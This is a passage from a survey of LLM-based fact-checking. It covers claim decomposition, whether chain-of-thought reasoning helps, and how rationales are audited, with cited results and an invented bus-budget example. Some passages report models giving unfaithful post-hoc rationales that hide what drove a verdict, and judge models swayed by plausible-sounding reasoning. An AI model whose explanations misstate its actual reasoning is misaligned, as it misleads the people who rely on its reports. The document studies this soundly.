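A builder can soften the rule by averaging the parts' scores. Hu and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply, and accepted the claim if the result was above 0.5. They avoided using the lowest score because a single checking error could then decide the verdict. But with this method, a claim with a false part can also pass. If four parts score 0.9 and the false one scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 5 / (4/0.9 + 1/0.2) = 0.53, which is above 0.5.

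For the bus budget, it would be better to write the tolerance into the sub-claim, for instance "The bus budget fell by 18 to 22 percent in 2023", and keep the strict rule for the rest. The builder should set the tolerance before seeing any verdicts. Another option is a separate label for partly true claims. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting claims about numbers into questions helped most for those labelled "conflicting", apparently because it led to better evidence for claims that were partly right.

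### Splitting against judging the claim whole

Experiments on whether splitting improves accuracy have given mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) applied the all-parts rule and found almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4, while some smaller checkers improved and others got worse. Claims usually had two to four parts, so splitting required two to four times as many checks. The paper advised against splitting until it brought a clear benefit.

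Hu and colleagues argued that the strength of the checker explains much of the disagreement. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing scores 50. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, a MiniCheck model scored 80.0 on whole claims and between 71.1 and 76.8 on split ones, depending on how they were split. AlignScore, a weaker checker, scored 54.8 on whole claims and between 52.2 and 56.9 on split ones. Splitting clearly hurt MiniCheck and improved AlignScore's score by at most 2.1 points. AlignScore was barely better than guessing with or without splitting.

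They express the trade-off in a formula. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k. Without splitting, performance is

A(k_o) × (1 − e_r),

where k_o is the complexity of the original claim and e_r is the chance that retrieval goes wrong. With splitting, it is

A(k_d) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r),

where k_d is the lower complexity of the parts, E_d is the error from splitting and E_r is the retrieval error accumulated over all the parts.

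This example uses invented values of e_r = 0.05, E_d = 0.05 and E_r = 0.10. If splitting raises a weak checker's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90, performance rises from 0.76 to 0.77. If it raises a strong checker's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92, performance falls from 0.84 to 0.79. Hu and colleagues did not measure E_d or E_r. The formula uses one accuracy term for all the parts, so it leaves out how errors on separate parts add up and probably overstates the benefit of splitting.

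Zheng and Lee found that splitting HoVer's multi-step claims did more harm as the claims became more complex, whereas the formula suggests it should help more. They checked whole and split claims with the same MiniCheck model and measured F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1 or, as here, 100. Splitting lowered F1 from 82.6 to 78.4 on two-step claims and from 67.0 to 53.1 on four-step ones.

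This is probably because the steps in a HoVer claim depend on one another. For example, splitting the made-up claim "The director of the film that won the prize was born in Lyon" may produce "The director was born in Lyon", which nobody can check without knowing which film won.

Zheng and Lee conclude that judging a claim whole with a chain of thought works better than splitting it. They observed that GPT-4o already goes through the key facts one by one when it reasons this way. To get the same behavior from a small model, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GPT-4o's reasoning. They then had it write an argument for every possible verdict on each training claim, and trained it to prefer the argument for the correct one. The small model averaged 82.1, against 77.0 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and 65.7 for MiniCheck on split claims. But it had an advantage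 because it had trained on other claims from the same datasets. MiniCheck's drop from 73.3 on whole claims to 65.7 on split claims is better evidence against splitting, because the checker stayed the same, though the FActScore-style prompt used to split the claims may have caused part of the drop.

### Evidence that matches each part

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (February 2026) argues that earlier results conflict because the studies supplied different evidence with each part of a claim. The study used 399 complex rumours from Twitter, with news articles published within two days of the events. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim and marked the sentences that justified the label. The reasoning model Qwen3-14B judged the rumours under several conditions and combined the parts itself, without a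 fixed rule.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Parts, each with all the evidence and the correct label | 0.587 |
| Parts, each with matching evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts, each with matching evidence and the correct label | 0.627 |

The gain of 0.0625 in the last row is the paper's main evidence for splitting. However, the model had received the correct label for every part, which a checker in real use would not have. With matching evidence but no labels, it scored lower than on whole claims. When Qwen's own predictions replaced the correct labels, the score with matching evidence was 0.596. That is still above 0.564, but scores varied considerably between runs and the test set was apparently smaller. With predicted labels and all the evidence repeated for each part, the score fell to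 0.434.

The study also tested claim splitting on two other datasets, repeating all the evidence for each part and giving no labels. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, F1 fell by 0.0672, from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact it fell by 0.0113, which could be chance. Neither dataset had evidence marked for each part, so it is unclear whether matching evidence would have prevented the larger loss. Together, the results suggest that matching evidence helps only when the answers for the parts are also reliable.

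Qwen called 24.2 percent of the test sub-claims false, when only 8.7 percent were, and most of its "false" labels were wrong. Under a strict all-parts rule, these errors would refute many true claims. A second checker, a graph neural network, answered "unverified" much more often. It was less accurate on the sub-claims, but its labels led to a similar average score on the whole claims (0.584), with very large variation between runs. The paper recommends checkers that abstain when unsure, but abstaining can also miss false sub-claims, and the graph neural network caught only about 4 percent of them.

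Evidence that matches each part of a claim can also mislead when the pieces come from different events. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls this patchwork support. Suppose someone claims that the bus budget fell by 25 percent in 2023. One entry in the accounts shows a cut in 2023 and another shows a separate cut of 25 percent, so a careless checker could find support for both parts of a false claim.

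Dey and Collomosse tested whether it helps to check the evidence against the full claim again after checking its parts. Their first method split claims by a fixed list of questions: who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, this lowered the accuracy of Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, from 88.7 to 61.1 percent. Adding the check against the full claim raised it to 78.7 percent. Splitting each claim into however many facts it contained worked better still, at 93.3 percent, so the fixed list seems to have caused most of the drop in accuracy.

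Flexible splitting raised accuracy in six of the twelve combinations of three small models and four datasets, and lowered it in the other six by up to 7.4 points. In all twelve, however, a separate model judged more often that the evidence cited for a "supported" verdict established the claim. Splitting can therefore be useful to an auditor even when it does not make verdicts more accurate.

### How finely to split

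To find the best number of parts, Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine statements from Bing Chat answers and told GPT-4o to split each text into an exact number of parts. For texts with one statement, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell to 0.85 with nine parts. For texts with five statements, F1 was 0.75 without splitting, 0.86 with three or four parts and 0.79 with nine. The best number of parts never exceeded the number of statements.

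The best size for each part of a claim also depends on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measured a checker's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama3-8B was most confident when each part held one fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident when each part held about four.

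Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each part in two, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. On two-fact and four-fact claims from Perplexity, an AI search service, accuracy was about 0.12 higher on average than with existing methods. On ChatGPT's claims, which were harder to check, confidence rose but accuracy did not, and on the four-fact claims accuracy fell well below that of the other methods. Confidence is therefore risky to optimise without labelled claims to test against.

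*Distill and Align* (2026) compared this method with others over six test settings. FActScore averaged 22.9 parts per text and an F1 of 65.5, while the confidence-trained method averaged 1.7 parts and an F1 of 65.9. The paper's own splitter, trained on the checker's accuracy and the quality of the parts, averaged 8.1 parts and an F1 of 71.8. The confidence-trained method caught only 8 percent of the unsupported long answers from Bing Chat. Its coarse parts may explain this, since a search for a whole paragraph is less likely to find evidence against one sentence in it. But that method also used a different and probably weaker checker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of parts.

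### Choosing for a particular checker

Developers with a strong checker should start by judging each claim as a whole, especially if the claim is short or its parts depend on one another. Splitting is more promising for texts that make several independent statements, if the system can find separate evidence for each. It may also be useful when someone needs to see which part failed, even if accuracy stays the same.

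The number of independent statements in a claim is a sensible upper limit on the number of parts. Causes, comparisons and dates should stay inside the part they belong to. For the bus budget, this gives the same three sub-claims as before, about the mayor, the size of the 2023 cut and the record. The sub-claim about the record needs both entries from the accounts, so it can't be checked if only the 2023 entry is supplied as "matching" evidence.

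Published results vary too much to settle whether a new system should split claims. The builder can run the same checker on a few hundred labelled claims, once whole and once split, and count the errors on true and false claims separately. If splitting catches more false claims but also refutes more true ones, the better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. The system can also check each claim both ways and send it to a person when the verdicts differ.

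## Whether written reasoning makes verdicts more accurate

Written reasoning makes verdicts more accurate on some claims and less accurate on others. Zhang and Gao found that GPT-3.5 did worse on news claims when it reasoned first. Outside fact-checking, *To CoT or not to CoT?* reviewed more than 100 papers, tested 14 models, and found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Claim checking can involve arithmetic, such as comparing two budget cuts, but it also includes tasks that mostly take reading, such as deciding whether a news report confirms a rumour.

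### Deduction and inference to the best explanation

*Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECV, a benchmark built to find out which kinds of reasoning give models trouble. It contains 500 claims from each of three datasets. The VitaminC claims come from Wikipedia and have about one sentence of evidence each. CLIMATE-FEVER contains online claims about the climate, and PHEMEPlus contains rumours from social media. Claims in these two datasets have seven or eight sentences of evidence on average.

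Annotators marked whether each claim called for deductive or abductive reasoning. In deductive cases, the evidence settles the claim directly. For example, a post mentions the 148 passengers and crew of a plane that crashed in the French Alps, but a news report lists 144 passengers and six crew, a total of 150, which refutes the claim.

In abductive cases the evidence is incomplete, and the checker has to infer the most plausible explanation. One such claim is that climate change on Pluto is probably seasonal. The evidence describes Neptune's long seasons but never mentions Pluto. RECV counts the claim as supported, on the grounds that Pluto is near Neptune and probably has similar seasons.

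The team tested three models from 2023 and 2024, asking either for a verdict alone or for a rationale and then a verdict. These are the F1 scores without and with a rationale, for prompts with no worked examples.

| Claims | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.89 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.79 |
| PHEMEPlus | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

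Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped on VitaminC and hurt on the two more complex datasets. Their scores support this for CLIMATE-FEVER, where F1 also fell for all three models when the prompt included worked examples. On PHEMEPlus, however, F1 rose in five of the six comparisons. The harm there was mostly in the abductive cases, which included only 36 claims. With reasoning, GPT-4 got five more of these claims wrong in one comparison, and the number of errors changed by at most one in each of the others.

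The losses on CLIMATE-FEVER are harder to dismiss because nearly half of the additional errors were on deductive claims, which the evidence settled directly. When GPT-4 wrote a rationale before its verdict, its errors rose from 35 to 60 on the 398 deductive claims and from 21 to 48 on the 102 abductive claims.

The choice of labels may explain some of the abductive errors. The models could answer only "supported" or "refuted", and 88 of the 102 abductive claims were labelled "supported". A model that wrote out its reasoning about Pluto might identify the evidence as being about another planet, and then reject the claim. Many people would consider "not enough evidence" the better answer if that label were available. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues also observed that the models tended not to commit to a verdict when the evidence was incomplete, although they regard this as a weakness in reasoning.

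### A small model trained to reason

The largest reported gain from written reasoning comes from a very small model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write rationales for 30,400 pairs of claims and documents, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the small model on the remaining 24,100. The trained model writes a short rationale, then gives a verdict on whether the document supports the claim.

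On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of document-checking datasets, the model's balanced accuracy was 78.1, where guessing scores 50. A second version, trained on the same examples without the rationales, scored 57.5. Prompting the original model to reason step by step, without this training, lowered its score from 55.7 to 51.4.

The reasoning probably contributed less than 20.6 points, because the version without it did suspiciously badly. Training on 24,100 examples had improved that version by only 1.8 points. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it scored 21.7, so low that reversing all its answers would have made it a fairly good checker. A fault in the training or answer format seems a more likely cause than the lack of reasoning. MiniCheck, which has seven times as many parameters and writes no rationale, scored 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact.

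Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer either directly or after a chain of thought, and found no difference in its scores. They still considered the chain of thought useful because people can read it and spot errors. This result is compatible with ThinknCheck's if a very small model needs to write down steps that a larger one can do internally, but the weak comparison in ThinknCheck leaves this explanation uncertain.

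Rao and colleagues also sorted the model's outputs into ten equal groups by rationale length and found that accuracy was highest in the middle groups. With very short rationales, the model tended to accept claims that merely reused the document's wording, and with very long ones, it tended to reject claims that the document supported. These results do not show that trimming long rationales would improve accuracy because, as the team points out, harder claims also lead to longer rationales. Settling the question would require comparing rationales of different lengths for the same claims.

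Reasoning did little to improve accuracy on arithmetic. ThinknCheck got 52.2 percent right on claims based on school mathematics problems, where guessing would get 50 percent. Training on about 1,000 more examples, some from the same set of problems, raised its accuracy to 61.0 percent. A model like this would be a poor choice for checking the bus-budget claim, at least without a calculator.

### Choosing among several lines of reasoning

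A model may reason differently each time it sees the same claim, so a system can collect several attempts and pick one. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) tried this on claims about numbers to deal with what they call reasoning drift, where a model starts out correctly, then misreads some of the evidence and moves away from the right answer.

One claim was that Kenya's diaspora remittances had reached a record of over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence confirmed the figure, and another gave the record as 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, treated the two figures as a disagreement and answered "conflicting". The team found drift in about 34 percent of 100 sampled claims. GPT-4o-mini was right only 69 percent of the time in the first round of labelling, so human annotators checked and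 corrected its labels.

The remedy has two parts. First, the model writes ten rationales for the claim, each with a verdict. Then a separate model, the verifier, gives each attempt a score, and the system returns the attempt with the highest one. If c is the claim, and rⱼ and vⱼ are the rationale and verdict of attempt j, the system picks the j with the largest

s(c, rⱼ, vⱼ).

The team trained the verifier on attempts to check claims with known verdicts, marking each attempt 1 if its verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.

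With a single attempt, Llama's F1 on the QuanTemp dataset was 44.8. A majority vote over ten attempts scored 46.2, and the verifier's choice scored 53.2. The paper's headline gain of 18.8 percent is the relative increase from 44.8 to 53.2, a difference of 8.4 points. The paper attributes this gain to an adaptive version, which makes ten attempts only when the claim looks complex, but that version's reported F1 was slightly higher, at 53.9. It also ran 1.8 times as fast. For GPT-4o-mini, the verifier raised F1 from 47.3 to 49.2, and the adaptive version reached 51.0.

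The verifier can pick a correct answer that a majority vote would reject. On a claim about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine of the ten attempts gave the wrong answer, "conflicting", and the verifier picked the tenth, which was correct. It also missed many such correct answers. A perfect verifier would have scored 72.9 with the same attempts from Llama.

These figures measure the benefit of choosing well among ten attempts, not the benefit of writing a rationale, because the single attempt had one too. It is also unclear how much the verifier relies on the reasoning, since its training rewarded bad reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) turned the approach into a public competition. The stronger of the two verifiers in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* received only the claim and each attempt's verdict, with none of the reasoning.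 It reached an F1 of 59.0 on the competition's English claims, but only 12.7 on the "conflicting" label.

### Models that already reason

A reasoning model is most usefully compared with a similar standard model. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The models were given only the claim and the speaker's name, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or an option for insufficient information. Seo and colleagues gave models a document with each claim, and compared two standard models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. All scores are F1 out of 100.

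| Task | Standard model | Reasoning model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, no documents | GPT-4o: 26 | o1: 38 | +12 |
| PolitiFact, no documents | GPT-4o: 26 | o3-mini: 27 | +1 |
| PolitiFact, no documents | DeepSeek-V3: 25 | DeepSeek-R1: 31 | +6 |
| PolitiFact, no documents | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 32 | Flash Thinking: 29 | −3 |
| Claims with documents | Llama 3.3 70B: 78.1 | R1-trained version: 81.7 | +3.6 |
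| Claims with documents | Qwen2.5 32B: 81.2 | R1-trained version: 82.9 | +1.7 |

Most of these gains are small, and the paired models may differ in more than their reasoning. Access to evidence made a much larger difference. Web search raised GPT-4o's score on the PolitiFact claims from 26 to 76, partly because the search often found PolitiFact's own article. Summaries of fact-checking articles raised the scores of all the models in the PolitiFact rows to between 88 and 91. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models lack the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary could copy the answer.

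Errors in the test labels can also affect scores more than reasoning does. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, the scores of nine checkers rose by 8 to 13 points. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, behind both of the R1-trained models. RECV also contains at least one doubtful label. It labels as refuted the claim that Peking University is in a unitary sovereign state in East Asia, although this accurately describes China.

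All the models in the table are from early 2025 or earlier. The newer evidence comes from related tasks, on models that let the user switch thinking off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude models and a Qwen model judge sources. They rated a source as more trustworthy when it described its methods plausibly, and nonsensical numbers hardly affected their judgments. Thinking did not correct this in any of the four models, and in three it slightly or moderately increased the effect of a plausible presentation.

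*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Claude gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning and only 0.2 on reading comprehension. If claim checking follows the same pattern, thinking should help most when a verdict depends on combining several facts. However, Claude's reading comprehension score was probably close to perfect without thinking, which would have left little room for improvement.

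Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" seems to improve its answers too little to justify the extra time. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that such prompts brought reasoning models only marginal gains and took 20 to 80 percent more time. They did not test claim checking in particular.

### What produces a gain

When a prompt that asks for reasoning improves accuracy, the cause may be more computation, clearer instructions, better use of the evidence, or something else.

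Wei and colleagues tested their suggestion that written steps help by letting a model use more computation on problems that need it. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of steps, the extra computation did not help. Adding computation through majority voting also brought little or no benefit. In tests by Chungkham and colleagues, ten attempts took about ten times as much computation as one, but the vote raised Llama's F1 by only 1.4 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's by 2.2.

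Clearer instructions can matter as much as reasoning. In RECV, adding worked examples to a prompt that asked only for a verdict raised GPT-4's F1 on VitaminC from 0.86 to 0.90, while having it write a rationale without examples raised it to 0.88. Seo and colleagues found that nine worked examples raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that a more detailed prompt raised the share of false scientific claims that GPT-5 labelled correctly from 33 to 75 percent.

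Prompt names can also make comparisons misleading. Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, tried 24 prompts on open models and found that no format was best for every model. All the prompts asked for an explanation before the answer, and the group called "chain of thought" only added the sentence "Let's think step-by-step", so the comparison can't be used to judge verdicts given without reasoning. On the task of matching claims to articles, two of the three main models did best with prompts that defined the labels in more detail.

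Better use of evidence is the hardest of the three to isolate. For the bus-budget claim, a model that has to write down the largest earlier cut must look at the 2011 entry, which it might otherwise skip. The errors ThinknCheck made when its rationales were short fit this account, because the model seemed to match words without checking what the document established. But the claims that got short rationales may have differed in other ways too.

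A builder can separate the causes to some extent by running the same labelled claims under several conditions.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| A short and a detailed prompt, both asking for the verdict alone | The instructions matter |
| The detailed prompt with and without written reasoning | The reasoning matters, for whatever cause |
| Written reasoning and a vote over many direct verdicts, at equal cost | Reasoning does more than spend computation |
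| The gain from reasoning with all the evidence, and with only the relevant passages | Reasoning helps the model find what matters |

The vote is an imperfect control because separate attempts cannot build on one another the way steps in a chain can. With a reasoning model, the builder also has to turn off thinking in the direct conditions. Otherwise the model reasons anyway, and the comparison measures only the effect of asking it to reason twice.

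It is better to count the individual changes than to compare two averages. If reasoning corrects b verdicts and spoils c out of n, the gain in accuracy is

(b − c) / n.

On a test of 77 LSAT questions, thinking corrected six of Claude Opus 4's answers and spoiled none, a gain of 7.8 points. If thinking made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. GPT-5 had four corrections and no losses, for which the same calculation gives 0.125, so its gain could easily be luck. Accuracy can also stay the same while many verdicts change, for instance if reasoning corrects 15 and spoils 15 others. Some verdicts change between runs even without reasoning, so the builder should first run the direct prompt twice and count how many change.

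### Accuracy and faithfulness

Asking for reasoning can make verdicts more accurate even if the rationales are unfaithful. Suppose the prompt leads the model to pay more attention to who made each claim, and most of the mayor's claims in the test set are false. The model might then reject more of the mayor's claims and score higher, while its rationales discuss only the budget figures. The verifier in *Think Right, Not More* would score such attempts highly if their verdicts were right, and ThinknCheck's filter would have kept them as training examples. Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues warn that the rationales in RECV may be only "a plausible post-hoc explanation generated by the model".

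A rationale can also be faithful when writing it makes the verdict less accurate. A model might correctly answer "refuted" when asked for the bus-budget verdict alone. Asked to reason first, it might miscalculate the 2011 cut as 15 percent instead of 25, conclude that the 2023 cut was the largest, and answer "supported". The rationale would then accurately record how the model reached the wrong verdict. A builder who read it could fix the problem by adding a calculator. In the other case, the mayor's influence would not show up in the rationale or the score.

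## Checking the rationale against the evidence and the verdict

Accuracy scores do not measure how well a checker reasoned, so an auditor also has to read its rationale. The auditor needs only the claim, the evidence, the rationale and the verdict, not access to the model. The auditor checks whether the evidence supports each factual statement, whether each inference follows from what precedes it, and whether the rationale as a whole supports the verdict.

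The following invented rationale for the bus-budget claim comes with the right verdict, "refuted", and fails on all three counts.

| Step in the rationale | Does the evidence support it? | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The budget fell from 50 to 41 million in 2023." | Yes | No inference |
| 2. "That is 18 percent, close enough to 20." | No new facts | Yes, for a lenient checker |
| 3. "In 2011 it fell from 40 to 30 million, after the state withdrew a grant." | The figures, but not the grant | No inference |
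| 4. "That is a cut of 20 percent." | No new facts | No, 10/40 is 25 percent |
| 5. "So the 2011 cut was larger." | No new facts | Yes, because 20 is more than 18 |
| 6. "The claim is essentially accurate." | No new facts | No, a larger earlier cut refutes it |

The contradiction at the end is the easiest fault to find, because a reader can see without the accounts that "essentially accurate" is inconsistent with "refuted". The withdrawn grant is harder to spot because it appears in a sentence whose figures are right, and a reader has to check the accounts to find that they do not mention it. The wrong percentage does not change the result of the comparison here, but if the model had arrived at 15 percent instead of 20, it would have reversed it.

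An auditor should also check for omissions in the rationale. This one contains nothing about whether the mayor made the cut, which would be a serious omission if the verdict were "supported".

### What audits have found

Kim and colleagues listed nine types of error for their 2024 study of explanations by GPT-3.5. Their running example is a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of political jokes, when the evidence credits the list to Fritz Edmunds. Six types are failures of grounding. The explanation can get a name, an event or a description wrong, and in each case it can either garble the evidence ("Fritz Foxworthy") or add something that isn't in it (Elon Musk). The other three are flawed logic, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and irrelevant evidence, such as the remark that Foxworthy is famous for his redneck jokes.

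Human raters looked for these errors in 20 explanations from each of several methods. They found 25 errors with a plain prompt and 42 with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Only one explanation from the second prompt had no errors. Some of the increase may be due to longer text, since even true but irrelevant remarks counted as errors. When copies of the model debated the errors before one of them rewrote the explanation, the count fell to 17, but 14 of the 20 explanations still had at least one error.

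A sound rationale can also differ from the one an expert would write. *Beyond Verdicts* compared models' rationales with experts' on 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real study. The models had to explain what was wrong with each claim, such as a hasty generalisation. GPT-5 then split each explanation into separate lines of reasoning, made up of the relevant findings, their mismatch with the claim and the type of fallacy.

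With the full studies and a detailed prompt, only 19 percent of GPT-5's 158 lines of reasoning matched one in the expert's review. But 82 percent either matched the expert's or were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. This share was 87 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 80 percent for Qwen3-32B, so reasoning that differed from the expert's was usually still good.

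These figures cover only explanations that came with the right verdict, and they depend heavily on one author's judgment. In a first pass, 50 percent of Qwen's lines of reasoning differed from the expert's but were grounded. The author then rechecked those that had failed, knowing which model had written them, and the figure rose to 81 percent.

The verdicts are harder to interpret, because every claim in the set is false and a model that rejected everything would score 100 percent. GPT-5's rise from 33 to 75 percent with the detailed prompt came mostly from a drop in "not enough information" answers, from 46.8 to 9.5 percent. The prompt may have made the model read the studies better, or only made it more willing to reject claims. All three models scored higher without a study than with one, and GPT-5 reached 84.9 percent without one. They may have recalled published reviews of the claims,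 or the claims may just have sounded false. Because the set contains no true claims, it can't show how many of those the models would also have rejected.

Code review allows that test, because a program that meets its specification is like a true claim and a program with a bug is like a false one. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of the correct programs when it had to give only a verdict, 59 percent when it also had to explain the verdict, and 73 percent when it had to propose a fix as well. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell only from 2.4 percent to zero. The prompt asked for the verdict first, so the explanations cannot have caused the extra rejections. Asking for them seems to have been enough to make the model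 stricter. Mistral Small, by contrast, rejected slightly fewer correct programs on the same tasks when it had to explain its verdict.

GPT-4o also judged whether each rationale supported its verdict. For four of the models, it found outright contradictions in roughly 2 to 6 percent of reviews. Of the 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, 93 percent were rejections with reasons that read like an approval. Of the 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's reviews, 88 percent were approvals that went on to list defects, which a user who looked only at the verdict would miss.

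Even when a model rightly rejected a faulty program, its diagnosis often did not match the recorded one. GPT-4o's rationales described the symptom correctly in at least about 95 percent of cases, but named the right type of bug in only 58 to 71 percent. The lower figures probably understate the model's accuracy. In the paper's example, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified that condition, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it called the fault missing logic rather than a wrong value.

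*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes clearer cases of right verdicts with wrong reasons, found in the search for security flaws. In one case, a program releases a block of memory and then reads from it, a bug known as use-after-free. A model reported the bug but relied on an outdated comment about what another function does. It therefore put the bug in the wrong place, and an engineer who trusted the explanation would repair the wrong line.

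The team then had six models fill in a structured record of their reasoning, with separate fields for the variables, the order of events, the rule broken and the verdict. Software can compare most of these fields with the code. Flaws were about as common in records with right verdicts as in those with wrong ones. Errors in the order or effect of memory operations appeared in 39 percent of each group. Conclusions did not fit the recorded steps in 64 percent of records with right verdicts and 59 percent of those with wrong ones. Finding such a flaw barely helped predict whether the verdict was wrong. Some of the flaws may be slips in filling out a demanding form.

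### Checking one step at a time

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a dataset for testing automatic checkers of reasoning. Its main part has 1,002 chains of thought that three older models wrote to answer multi-step questions. Annotators marked each step as a statement of fact, an inference or both. They compared the factual claims with passages from Wikipedia, and they judged each inference on the assumption that the factual claims before it were true. If a model puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California's at 39.24 million, it can validly infer that Texas has more people, although its figure for Texas is wrong. Annotators did not label inferences that came after a faulty one, so everything after the miscalculated 20 percent in the bus-budget rationale would go unjudged.

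In 77 percent of the chains, at least one step lacked full support, and 19 percent contained a faulty inference. Support was often missing because the search failed to find it. Of the 40 unsupported steps the team examined, 21 were true. These steps are still ungrounded, but they need better evidence, not necessarily a different verdict.

REVEAL was also used to compare judging a whole chain at once with judging it step by step. All four language models did better when they judged each step separately and a fixed rule rejected any chain with a step they judged bad. F1 rose from 62 to 76 for Google's PaLM 2 and from 36 to 72 for GPT-3. However, about 80 percent of the chains contained an error, which favours a rule that rejects readily. The models remained poor at recognising sound chains and tended to accept faulty inferences.

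*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks inferences with a solver, a program that works out whether one set of formulas implies another. A language model translates each step into a formula F. The solver then compares F with K, the set of everything it has accepted so far.

- If K implies F, the step passes.
- If K implies that F is false, the step is a contradiction.
- If K implies neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the source or in common sense. The step passes if the premise is compatible with K and the two together imply F. Otherwise it is ungrounded.

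A step that the model cannot express as a formula is untranslatable.

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the step to check is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The birth year alone does not imply this, so the model adds a common-sense premise about any person x in any year y:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

The step passes because 2023 − 2005 = 18. Feng and colleagues write that "at most 15" would contradict the premise. But someone who is at most 18 may also be at most 15, so the solver should label "at most 15" as ungrounded.

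In the bus-budget rationale, the solver should catch both the miscalculated percentage and the closing statement that the claim is accurate. It will catch the withdrawn grant only if the language model finds no such premise in the accounts, which leaves the step ungrounded. If the model invents one, the solver will accept it. To reduce this risk, the system can use a language model to judge each premise against the source. That judge accepted between 87 and 96 percent of the premises attributed to the source, depending on the task.

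The table gives the results for chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column follows from the published rates.

| Task | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with stated rules | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 80% |

A pass was therefore a strong sign of a right answer on the puzzles and a weak one on the biomedical questions. On each of the three tasks, most chains failed, usually because a step was ungrounded, but most of those that failed still reached the right answer. A pass guarantees only that the formulas follow from the premises. The language model may still have mistranslated a step or accepted a bad premise.

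### Who does the checking

A language model is the cheapest checker of rationales, but well-written text easily misleads it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo rated how well the explanations agreed with the evidence and gave every method an average of at least 4.7 out of 5, although human raters had found errors in 70 to 95 percent of the explanations they sampled. Its scores had a correlation of at most 0.15 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

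Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how much a judge model's verdicts change when it is shown another model's reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and got 23.2 percent right. Judge models then accepted or rejected each answer without reasoning of their own, once given only the answer and once given Qwen3-8B's reasoning as well. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published figures.

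| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84 → 96% | 50 → 86% | 58.2 → 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89 → 83% | 30 → 29% | 74.0 → 74.0% |
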